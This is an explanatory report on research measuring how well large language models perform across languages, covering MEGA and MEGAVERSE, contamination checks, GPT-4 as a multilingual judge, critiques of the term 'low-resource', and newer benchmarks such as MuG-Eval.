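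Comparing models only on the languages they share is fairer to the models, but it leaves out people whose language one of them does not support. Choudhury and Deshpande favoured choosing the model with the highest minimum score. By that rule, PaLM 2 would win on XCOPA if unsupported languages were excluded, since its lowest score was 89.1 and GPT-4's was 58.6, in Quechua. PaLM 2 would lose if unsupported languages counted as zero. Zero better reflects what PaLM 2 offers a Quechua speaker, although GPT-4 also did poorly in Quechua.

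### The ranking of language families

Ahuja and colleagues also ranked language families, and concluded that models did best in Germanic languages and worst in Bantu and Afro-Asiatic ones (the family of Arabic, Hausa and Amharic). Because they had run many more experiments on some families than on others, they weighted the scores:

family score = average performance × (experiments on the family ÷ all experiments)

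The weighting makes the imbalance worse. Basque had an average performance of 0.54 over 10 experiments, and the Iranian group 0.31 over 320. Since the total number of experiments is the same for both, only the products matter: 5.4 for Basque and 99.2 for Iranian. The Iranian group therefore ranks far above Basque, with a score about 18 times as high, even though the models did much better in Basque. (The group is mislabelled, too. It includes Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, which are Indo-Aryan languages.)

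This formula favors Germanic languages. English is in most of the datasets. Six of the 23 languages selected from Belebele and six of the 20 from XM-3600 are Germanic, while neither selection includes a Bantu language. The family score would put Germanic languages well above Bantu ones even if the models performed equally well on both.

XNLI allows a cleaner comparison because its questions are the same in every language. GPT-4 scored 84.9 per cent in English and 78.8 in German, against 73.1 in Arabic and 70.9 in Swahili, which is evidence that the two low-ranked families trail. But the Germanic lead depends on English, since German was level with Spanish and slightly behind French and Greek. GPT-4 did worse in Thai (68.8) and Urdu (68.1) than in Arabic or Swahili.

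### Scores far below chance

XStoryCloze offers two endings to each story, so random guessing would score about 50 per cent. PaLM 2 scored 53.1 per cent in English, 4.2 in Indonesian, 1.7 in Arabic and 0.7 in Hindi. To score 0.7 per cent by choosing endings, it would have had to distinguish the right ending from the wrong one in nearly every story and select the wrong one. PaLM 2 also scored 76.8 per cent in Hindi on XNLI, so it could process the language.

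Most of the answers must not have been counted, perhaps because the model replied in a form that the scoring program didn't recognise, Google's safety filter blocked the replies, or the model refused to answer. In their discussion of XStoryCloze, Ahuja and colleagues noted the very large gap between PaLM 2 and the GPT models but offered none of these explanations. They left Llama 2 out of that analysis because it scored zero in every language.

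They did consider answer formats elsewhere. On X-RiSAWOZ, models often added extra text, and the researchers had to search each reply for the part they needed. They thought Belebele scores were high partly because one-letter replies are easy to read. MEGA also includes an example of refusal. When Ahuja and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-Turbo solved examples in English, it often replied to Quechua and Haitian Creole questions that it didn't understand the language. With examples in the language of the question, it almost never did.

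Similar failures appear across the results. PaLM 2 scored 0.0 in Hebrew on Belebele, a four-choice test, and between 80.9 and 92.2 in the other 22 languages. The zero lowers its average from 86.9 to 83.2. On XCOPA, the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 scored zero in Tamil and Thai, while the 7-billion version scored about 50. In news summaries, all three Llama 2 versions scored 0.0 in English, yet one scored 35 or more in Arabic and Kyrgyz, supposedly beating GPT-4 in both languages.

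An unusable answer is as bad as a wrong one for a user, but the difference matters more to a developer. Developers may be able to fix a formatting problem with a better prompt or scoring rule, whereas a model that doesn't know a language needs more training. Some of the widest apparent language gaps in MEGAVERSE may come from formatting problems.

### Three checks for leaked test data

High scores can also be misleading, because most of the test sets are on the internet, where AI companies collect their training data. If a model has seen the questions and answers in training, its score partly reflects memory. This problem is known as contamination, and the two studies used three checks for it.

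In MEGA, Ahuja and colleagues asked GPT-4 to fill in a form with each dataset's task, languages, and question and answer structure. They treated a correct form as a reason to suspect that the test data had leaked, a partly correct one as weaker evidence, and a failure as no evidence. They also noted when each dataset came out and whether anyone could view its test questions online without downloading them.

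GPT-4 completed the form for eight of 15 datasets, including XNLI, PAWS-X and TyDiQA. It partly completed the form for XCOPA, XStoryCloze, IndicQA and the news summaries, and failed on a toxicity test and the two code-mixed datasets. But a model could learn a dataset's description from research papers without seeing a test question. GPT-4 also described the Indian version of XNLI correctly, although that dataset appeared in April 2022 and the researchers put the model's training cut-off at September 2021. Either GPT-4 had seen later text or it could guess the details from the original XNLI, in which case the check produced a false alarm.

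For MEGAVERSE, the team gave GPT-4 and PaLM 2 a quiz. Each item consisted of a real test example and three altered copies, and the model had to pick the original. The contamination value corrects the result for guessing:

value = (share correct − share expected by chance) ÷ (1 − share expected by chance)

With four options, chance is 25 per cent. A value of 0 means guessing, 1 means a perfect score, and 0.45 means the model picked the original roughly 59 per cent of the time. A model that does worse than chance gets a negative value.

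Ahuja and colleagues reported values by language, which MEGA's form could not provide. On XNLI, GPT-4 had 0.45 in both English and Urdu but only 0.08 in Chinese, while PaLM 2 had 0.37 in English and 0.36 in Chinese. On the parts-of-speech data, GPT-4's values included 0.41 in Arabic, 0.32 in Hindi, 0.21 in English and 0.03 in Italian. PaLM 2 had 0.04 in English and −0.17 in Hindi, which show no sign of memorisation.

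A high value doesn't always mean an inflated score. GPT-4 recognised far more of the Arabic sentences than the Italian ones, yet it labelled parts of speech much worse in Arabic (42.0) than in Italian (84.1). Its training data may have included the sentences without the labels. A model might also identify the original just because the altered copies read less naturally, which would be easier in a language it handles well.

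The third check, for open models, uses the order of a dataset's examples. Researchers can download these models and calculate the probability they assign to any text. If the examples are in arbitrary order, a model that was not trained on the dataset should assign the published order no higher a probability than a shuffled one. A model that consistently assigns the published order a higher probability has probably been trained on the file. The team used 5,000 examples per dataset, divided equally between its languages, and shuffled each portion 700 times. They judged a dataset contaminated if the p-value, the probability of a difference that large arising by chance, was below 0.001.

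| Dataset | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-RiSAWOZ | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| XCOPA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0007 |
| PAWS-X | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| XQuAD | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0164 |
| XStoryCloze | 0.0274 | 0.2743 | 0.2917 |
| XNLI | 0.0374 | 0.1148 | 0.4162 |

By this standard, 11 of the 18 combinations show contamination. The X-RiSAWOZ results are the least convincing, because the turns of a conversation follow a natural order. If the researchers shuffled individual turns, any competent model would assign a higher probability to the original order. The XCOPA results are more convincing, but Llama 2 7B scored between 49 and 53 per cent in seven of the ten languages, about the same as guessing, so any exposure to the test barely helped it.

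### Whether leaks hide a larger gap

In MEGA, Ahuja and colleagues argued that because of contamination the disparity between English and other languages "might be even greater" than they had measured. This doesn't follow from contamination alone, because leaked data can raise English scores too:

true gap = measured gap − (points leaks added in English − points leaks added in the other language)

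Suppose leaked test data added 10 points to a model's score in English and 4 in Urdu. The true gap between the two languages would then be six points smaller than the measured one. It would be larger than measured only if leaks had added more points in Urdu.

MEGA's form gave no information on this because it produced one result for a whole dataset. The results of the MEGAVERSE quiz were mixed. On XNLI, GPT-4 was equally good at recognising English and Urdu examples, so there is no reason to adjust the 17-point gap between its scores in those languages. It recognised far fewer Chinese examples, so its 10-point gap between English and Chinese may be too large. The results were in the direction MEGA suggested only for part-of-speech tagging, in languages such as Arabic and Hindi, and there recognising the examples seems to have had little effect on the scores.

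X-RiSAWOZ raises the same problem with Chinese in place of English. GPT-3.5-Turbo successfully completed 90.0 per cent of the Chinese dialogues and 71.7 per cent of the English ones. In the first version of MEGAVERSE, the team suspected that the Chinese original had leaked because it had been public for longer. This is plausible, but a fine-tuned model also chose the assistant's next action more accurately in Chinese than in English, so the Chinese dialogues may be easier or cleaner than the translations.

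### What Ahuja and colleagues recommended

The team thought smaller models needed the most work. They suggested building models for a single language or language family, and further training on the languages concerned. In the first version of the paper, they had already judged Llama 2 unready for use in Indian and African languages without such training.

Ahuja and colleagues wanted better ways to detect and prevent contamination, because multilingual test sets are expensive to replace. They also called for better measures of generated text, because they had found that reasonable news summaries often received very low scores. They wanted tests of fairness, bias and robustness in languages other than English, for which few datasets existed.

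## Choudhury's own conclusions and newer measurements, 2023 to 2026

In 2023, Choudhury published a comment in *Nature Human Behaviour* titled *Generative AI Has a Language Problem*. In a passage that MBZUAI later quoted, he argued that European languages in Latin and Cyrillic script dominate the training data, so models represent grammar, meaning and spelling in ways "strongly biased towards these languages". Choudhury thus counted Russian among the favoured languages, whereas the MEGA and MEGAVERSE teams contrasted Latin script with all others. MEGAVERSE's caption scores only partly support his view, because GPT-4-Vision did well in Russian but also in Thai.

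### Choudhury's reasons and remedies

MEGA looked mainly for technical causes, such as tokenizers and scarce training text. Choudhury gives more weight to history and to developers' incentives. He told MBZUAI in 2024 that Hindi has nearly 350 million speakers and Japanese about 130 million, yet for historical and economic reasons developers can draw on far more material in Japanese.

He also objects to ranking models by their average score across languages, as he and Deshpande did in 2021. In his view, this encourages developers to raise the average in the easiest way, by improving performance in languages such as English that their models already handle well. He thinks developers would probably gain more by putting part of that effort into other languages.

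These two claims are hard to reconcile. In an unweighted average, a point gained in Swahili counts as much as one gained in English, so if Swahili points are easier to gain, a developer trying to raise the average should already be working on Swahili. One explanation is that the averages leave out many of the weaker languages. Researchers at Alibaba surveyed more than 2,000 multilingual benchmarks and found that English was significantly over-represented, according to Tech Brew's *Studies explore challenges of AI for low-resource languages*. Another explanation is that a better score in Swahili may bring in less revenue than a better score in English.

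Choudhury describes a harm beyond poor answers. People learn the languages and move towards the cultures that bring economic benefits. If AI works well in only a few languages, speakers of the others have one more reason to give them up, and the world may lose the knowledge those communities have built. This prediction is difficult to test because schools, governments and employers often push people in the same direction.

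In January 2024, Choudhury gave a talk on large language models (LLMs), "LLMs for Everybody", at IISc (2024) in Bengaluru and again five days later in Hyderabad. According to the summary in IIIT Hyderabad's *Prof. Monojit Choudhury* (2024), he said that models are biased in how well they process most languages, in their knowledge of different cultures, and in their values. He wanted models that can reason across many moral values and cultural conventions. Accuracy tests can miss such problems, because a model might answer every translated question correctly in Hindi and still give a Hindi speaker advice based on American customs.

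Choudhury doesn't expect models to handle all of the world's roughly 6,000 languages equally well. He told MBZUAI that developers could aim to support two to three thousand with the data available, which is very ambitious. In 2020, he and his co-authors had found fewer than 300 languages above class 0, the group with virtually no data. Some text exists in many more. GlotLID, a program that identifies the language of a text, covers 2,102 languages (Song, Jeong and colleagues, *MuG-Eval*, 2025), but a program needs far less text to recognise a language than to write it well.

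By February 2026, he was calling for a ten-year effort by researchers, companies and governments around the world. Without it, he told MBZUAI, "we will miss the train". He was launching MBZUAI's *AI for the Global South*, a list of research questions that more than 40 experts drew up at a workshop sponsored by Microsoft. Sunayana Sitaram, the last-named author of MEGA, co-chaired the workshop. The document is a collective statement, but its pages on language take up several of Choudhury's themes.

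The contributors complained that developers often claim to support a language when they support only its standard form. They called such systems "technically multilingual but functionally unusable". They proposed judging access by whether people can complete a task in their own dialect. They also asked whether developers could build language technology from speech alone, for people who read little or whose language has little written text. They wanted essential services to keep a way for people to use them without AI.

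### GPT-4 as a judge

MEGA called for much wider testing, but hiring native speakers to grade outputs is slow and expensive, and speakers of some languages are hard to find. A cheaper method is to have a strong model do the grading. Choudhury had seen this work well when his team at Microsoft tried GPT-4 before its release. In 90 per cent of cases, GPT-4 agreed with people about whether a text was toxic. He thought GPT-4 was right in half of the remaining cases and that the other half were ambiguous.

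He then co-wrote *Are Large Language Model-based Evaluators the Solution to Scaling Up Multilingual Evaluation?* (Hada, Gumma and colleagues, 2023), a study of how well the method works outside English. The study used 7,373 texts in nine languages from a writing application that ran on GPT-4. The application had written documents from short prompts, continued existing passages or summarised them.

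Three people scored each text from 0 to 2 on how natural it sounded to a native speaker, the quality of its content, and how well it followed the instructions. They also marked whether it contained offensive material or invented facts. GPT-4 then rated the same texts by the same criteria. The table shows average agreement, measured by a weighted F1 score where 1 means identical ratings.

| Language | Among the human raters | Between GPT-4 and the human majority |
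|---|---|---|
| German | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| English | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Spanish | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Italian | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| French | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Brazilian Portuguese | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Chinese | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Czech | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Japanese | 0.91 | 0.78 |

These figures make GPT-4 look like a better judge than it was, because most of the texts were good. If 90 texts out of 100 deserve the top score, a judge that gives every text the top score will agree with people 90 times and miss all ten weak ones. GPT-4 tended towards this, usually giving a 2 even when people gave lower scores or disagreed with each other. In Portuguese and Chinese, the raters disagreed in 26 per cent of cases, and in those cases GPT-4 almost never gave a 0 or a 1. Japanese and Czech showed a similar pattern. More detailed instructions may have lowered GPT-4's scores slightly, and solved examples did not significantly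 change its agreement with people.

Agreement was lowest, at 0.76, on whether a text had followed the instructions, where agreement among people was 0.88. It was perfect on offensive content, but only because the texts contained almost none.

Hada and colleagues also shuffled a tenth of the words in a smaller set of texts to see whether GPT-4 would lower its score for naturalness. Its scores did not change for Chinese or Japanese documents written from a prompt. The researchers suggested that GPT-4 may be less sensitive in these languages, or that the languages have flexible word order. The second explanation is weak for Chinese, which relies heavily on word order. Neither language puts spaces between words, so the shuffling program may have failed to separate them.

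GPT-4 was grading its own text, and Hada and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models favour their own output. All nine languages also belong to class 4 or 5, the two best-supported groups, so the study's warning about low-resource languages is a reasonable extrapolation from Czech and Japanese. Hada and colleagues advised developers to check a model's ratings against those of native speakers in every language before relying on them. This is sound advice, but following it brings back some of the cost the method was supposed to save.

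### What the term "low-resource" hides

Wider testing also requires deciding which languages need help, and what kind. Choudhury and four co-authors wrote *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (Nigatu, Tonja and colleagues, 2024), which won an award at a leading language-technology conference. The title refers to the ancient puzzle in which Achilles never catches a tortoise that has a head start. Researchers keep improving technology for well-supported languages, so the level the others have to reach keeps rising.

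Nigatu and colleagues found 868 papers with "low-resource" or "under-resource" in the title or abstract and sorted 541 of them by hand. About 65 per cent of those dealt with languages that their authors considered low-resource. Many of the rest used the term for any task with few labelled examples, or for a shortage that researchers had created by removing data. The team then chose 150 of the papers about languages at random and recorded how each defined the term.

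The definitions drew on politics and money, on the number of speakers, experts and devices, on the available data and tools, and on how much say communities have in the technology. Data was the most common criterion, but authors used the word for different things, including labelled examples, raw text and text available online.

To show why this matters, Nigatu and colleagues compared languages that Joshi and colleagues had put in the same class. Cherokee and Kalaallisut, the official language of Greenland, are both in class 1. Cherokee is endangered, with only about 2,000 speakers, yet it has the second-highest of five levels of digital support. Kalaallisut has about 50,000 speakers, and schools teach in it, but its digital support is one level lower. More digital text could help Kalaallisut, but Cherokee most needs new speakers, and adding it to a language model would not produce them.

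Communities may also have reasons to limit the data researchers can use. In a project on Kanien'kéha, the Mohawk language, researchers recorded 24 hours of speech. Community members told them it would be inappropriate to use the voices of people who had died. The final collection was 3.46 hours long, which would seem like a loss to anyone counting only hours of data.

In *Study on the paradox of 'low-resource' languages wins Outstanding Paper Award* (2024), Choudhury told MBZUAI that it is "not particularly illuminating" to put Hindi, Arabic and Zulu in one category. Nigatu and colleagues recommend that researchers say exactly what a language lacks. They accept that this is difficult in studies of many languages, such as MEGAVERSE with its 83, but still ask for a clear definition. MEGAVERSE's average scores can show that a model does badly in a language, but not whether its speakers most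 need a better model, more online text or schools that teach the language.

A better model could plausibly help with Hindi, because the language has hundreds of millions of speakers and a large body of writing, though much less digital text than English. In an interview with Gulf News, Choudhury presented MBZUAI's Nanda, an open Hindi model with 10 billion parameters that runs on modest hardware. Its developers mixed English with Hindi during training, adapting a method from Jais, the university's Arabic model. According to Choudhury, the main difficulties were the shortage of Hindi data, the way Hindi forms its words, and its many dialects.

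He said the goal was a model that could match the best English ones, which is ambitious for one this small. Gulf News also reported that Nanda had stronger knowledge and reasoning in Hindi than other Hindi models of similar size, but Choudhury gave no test scores in the interview. MEGAVERSE had recommended this kind of single-language model. According to Tech Brew's summary of Stanford HAI's *Mind the (Language) Gap* (2025), models that cover many languages tend to do less well in each one and miss cultural context, while models for a single language may run short of training data.

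### Newer measurements of the gap

MuG-Eval, from May 2025, is the broadest of the newer tests. Song and colleagues tested eight models in 30 languages. They wanted to measure how well models write in a language without hiring native speakers or using another model as a judge, partly because of what Hada and colleagues had found. They had two copies of the same model work together in the target language and counted how often the pair succeeded.

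In the first task, one copy knows a secret word and the other must identify it from a list of 100 by asking up to 20 yes-or-no questions. Each answer can at best halve the list, so seven perfect questions would be enough (2<sup>7</sup> = 128). In the second, one copy has a passage from Belebele, the reading test also used in MEGAVERSE, and the other has a multiple-choice question about it. The copy with the question can ask up to ten yes-or-no questions before choosing one of four answers. In the third, one copy describes code in words and the other tries to rebuild it from the description.

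The ten low-resource languages were Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Kyrgyz, Nepali, Sinhala, Somali, Swahili, Telugu and Yoruba. Each cell gives the percentage of tasks completed in English, followed by the average percentage across those ten languages.

| Model | Secret word | Passage | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.7, 44.8 | 85.6, 58.8 | 88.4, 74.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.1, 49.9 | 85.9, 54.1 | 90.9, 72.1 |
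| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.4, 44.1 | 86.2, 57.1 | 89.0, 81.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72.1, 11.0 | 80.3, 36.6 | 84.8, 49.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53.6, 16.9 | 81.3, 45.1 | 75.6, 40.4 |

The gap depends heavily on the task and the model. Gemini 2.0 Flash was about seven points worse in the low-resource languages at describing and rebuilding code, but 29 points worse at asking about a passage. The open models, Qwen and Llama, had gaps of at least 35 points on every task. On the secret-word task, Qwen matched Gemini 2.5 Flash in English but almost always failed in the low-resource languages.

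The gap was much smaller for a middle group of ten languages, including Bengali, Hebrew, Korean, Thai and Ukrainian. On each of the three tasks, GPT-4o's average for this group was two to four points below its average for the ten best-supported languages. Script explains little of this pattern, because six of the ten middle languages use non-Latin scripts and half of the low-resource ones use the Latin alphabet. The amount of data seems to matter more. English still had an advantage over the other well-supported languages on the passage task, where GPT-4o scored 85.6 per cent in English and averaged about 76 in the other nine.

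Some of the measured gap may come from the test itself. Song and colleagues translated the secret words with Google Translate, which probably makes more mistakes in languages with less data. They also counted a task as failed if a model used the wrong format or language, or copied too much of the code into its description. These rules may explain why Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on code in the best-supported languages (74.6 per cent) than in the middle group (84.4 per cent).

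OpenAI and Google have since released much stronger models, so the gap at the end of 2026 may be considerably smaller than in these figures. MuG-Eval also included no Indigenous language of the Americas, so it cannot show whether models have improved in Quechua since MEGA.

Models can appear more capable on reading tests. The best scores on the original Belebele, where a model sees the passage and the question together, were about 95 per cent, compared with about 80 on Song and colleagues' version. They think the difference is partly due to ambiguous questions that the models wrote. Emarat Al Youm reported a similar contrast in *MBZUAI Develops a Benchmark for Understanding 13 Arabic Dialects* (August 2026). The university's researchers found that models understood Arabic speakers much better than they could speak like them. MEGAVERSE's translation tests had suggested a similar pattern in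 2024.

AI models are also weak in knowledge of local life. Atnafu Lambebo Tonja, who co-wrote the study of the term "low-resource" with Choudhury, later worked on Afri-MCQA, a set of more than 7,500 questions and answers about food, traditions, history and daily life in 12 African countries. The same questions appear in English and in 15 African languages, using text, speech and images. This helps researchers tell whether a model fails a question in Hausa about a ceremony, for example, because it lacks the knowledge or because it can't understand the language. Many of the most advanced models struggled, according to MBZUAI (2026).

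Newer tokenizers have reduced the difference in cost between English and languages such as Yoruba without removing it. Wu and colleagues found in 2026 that translation into English can still recover a good deal of accuracy in some low-resource languages. In an interview with Stanford University (2025), the computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo called translation "a good bootstrap" that was unlikely to solve the problem. Koyejo's team had found that Vietnamese baselines built with automatic translation often failed, with wording that made sense word by word but was highly unnatural to Vietnamese speakers. Koyejo said another solution was to collect more data from the communities themselves, but warned that this was also difficult.
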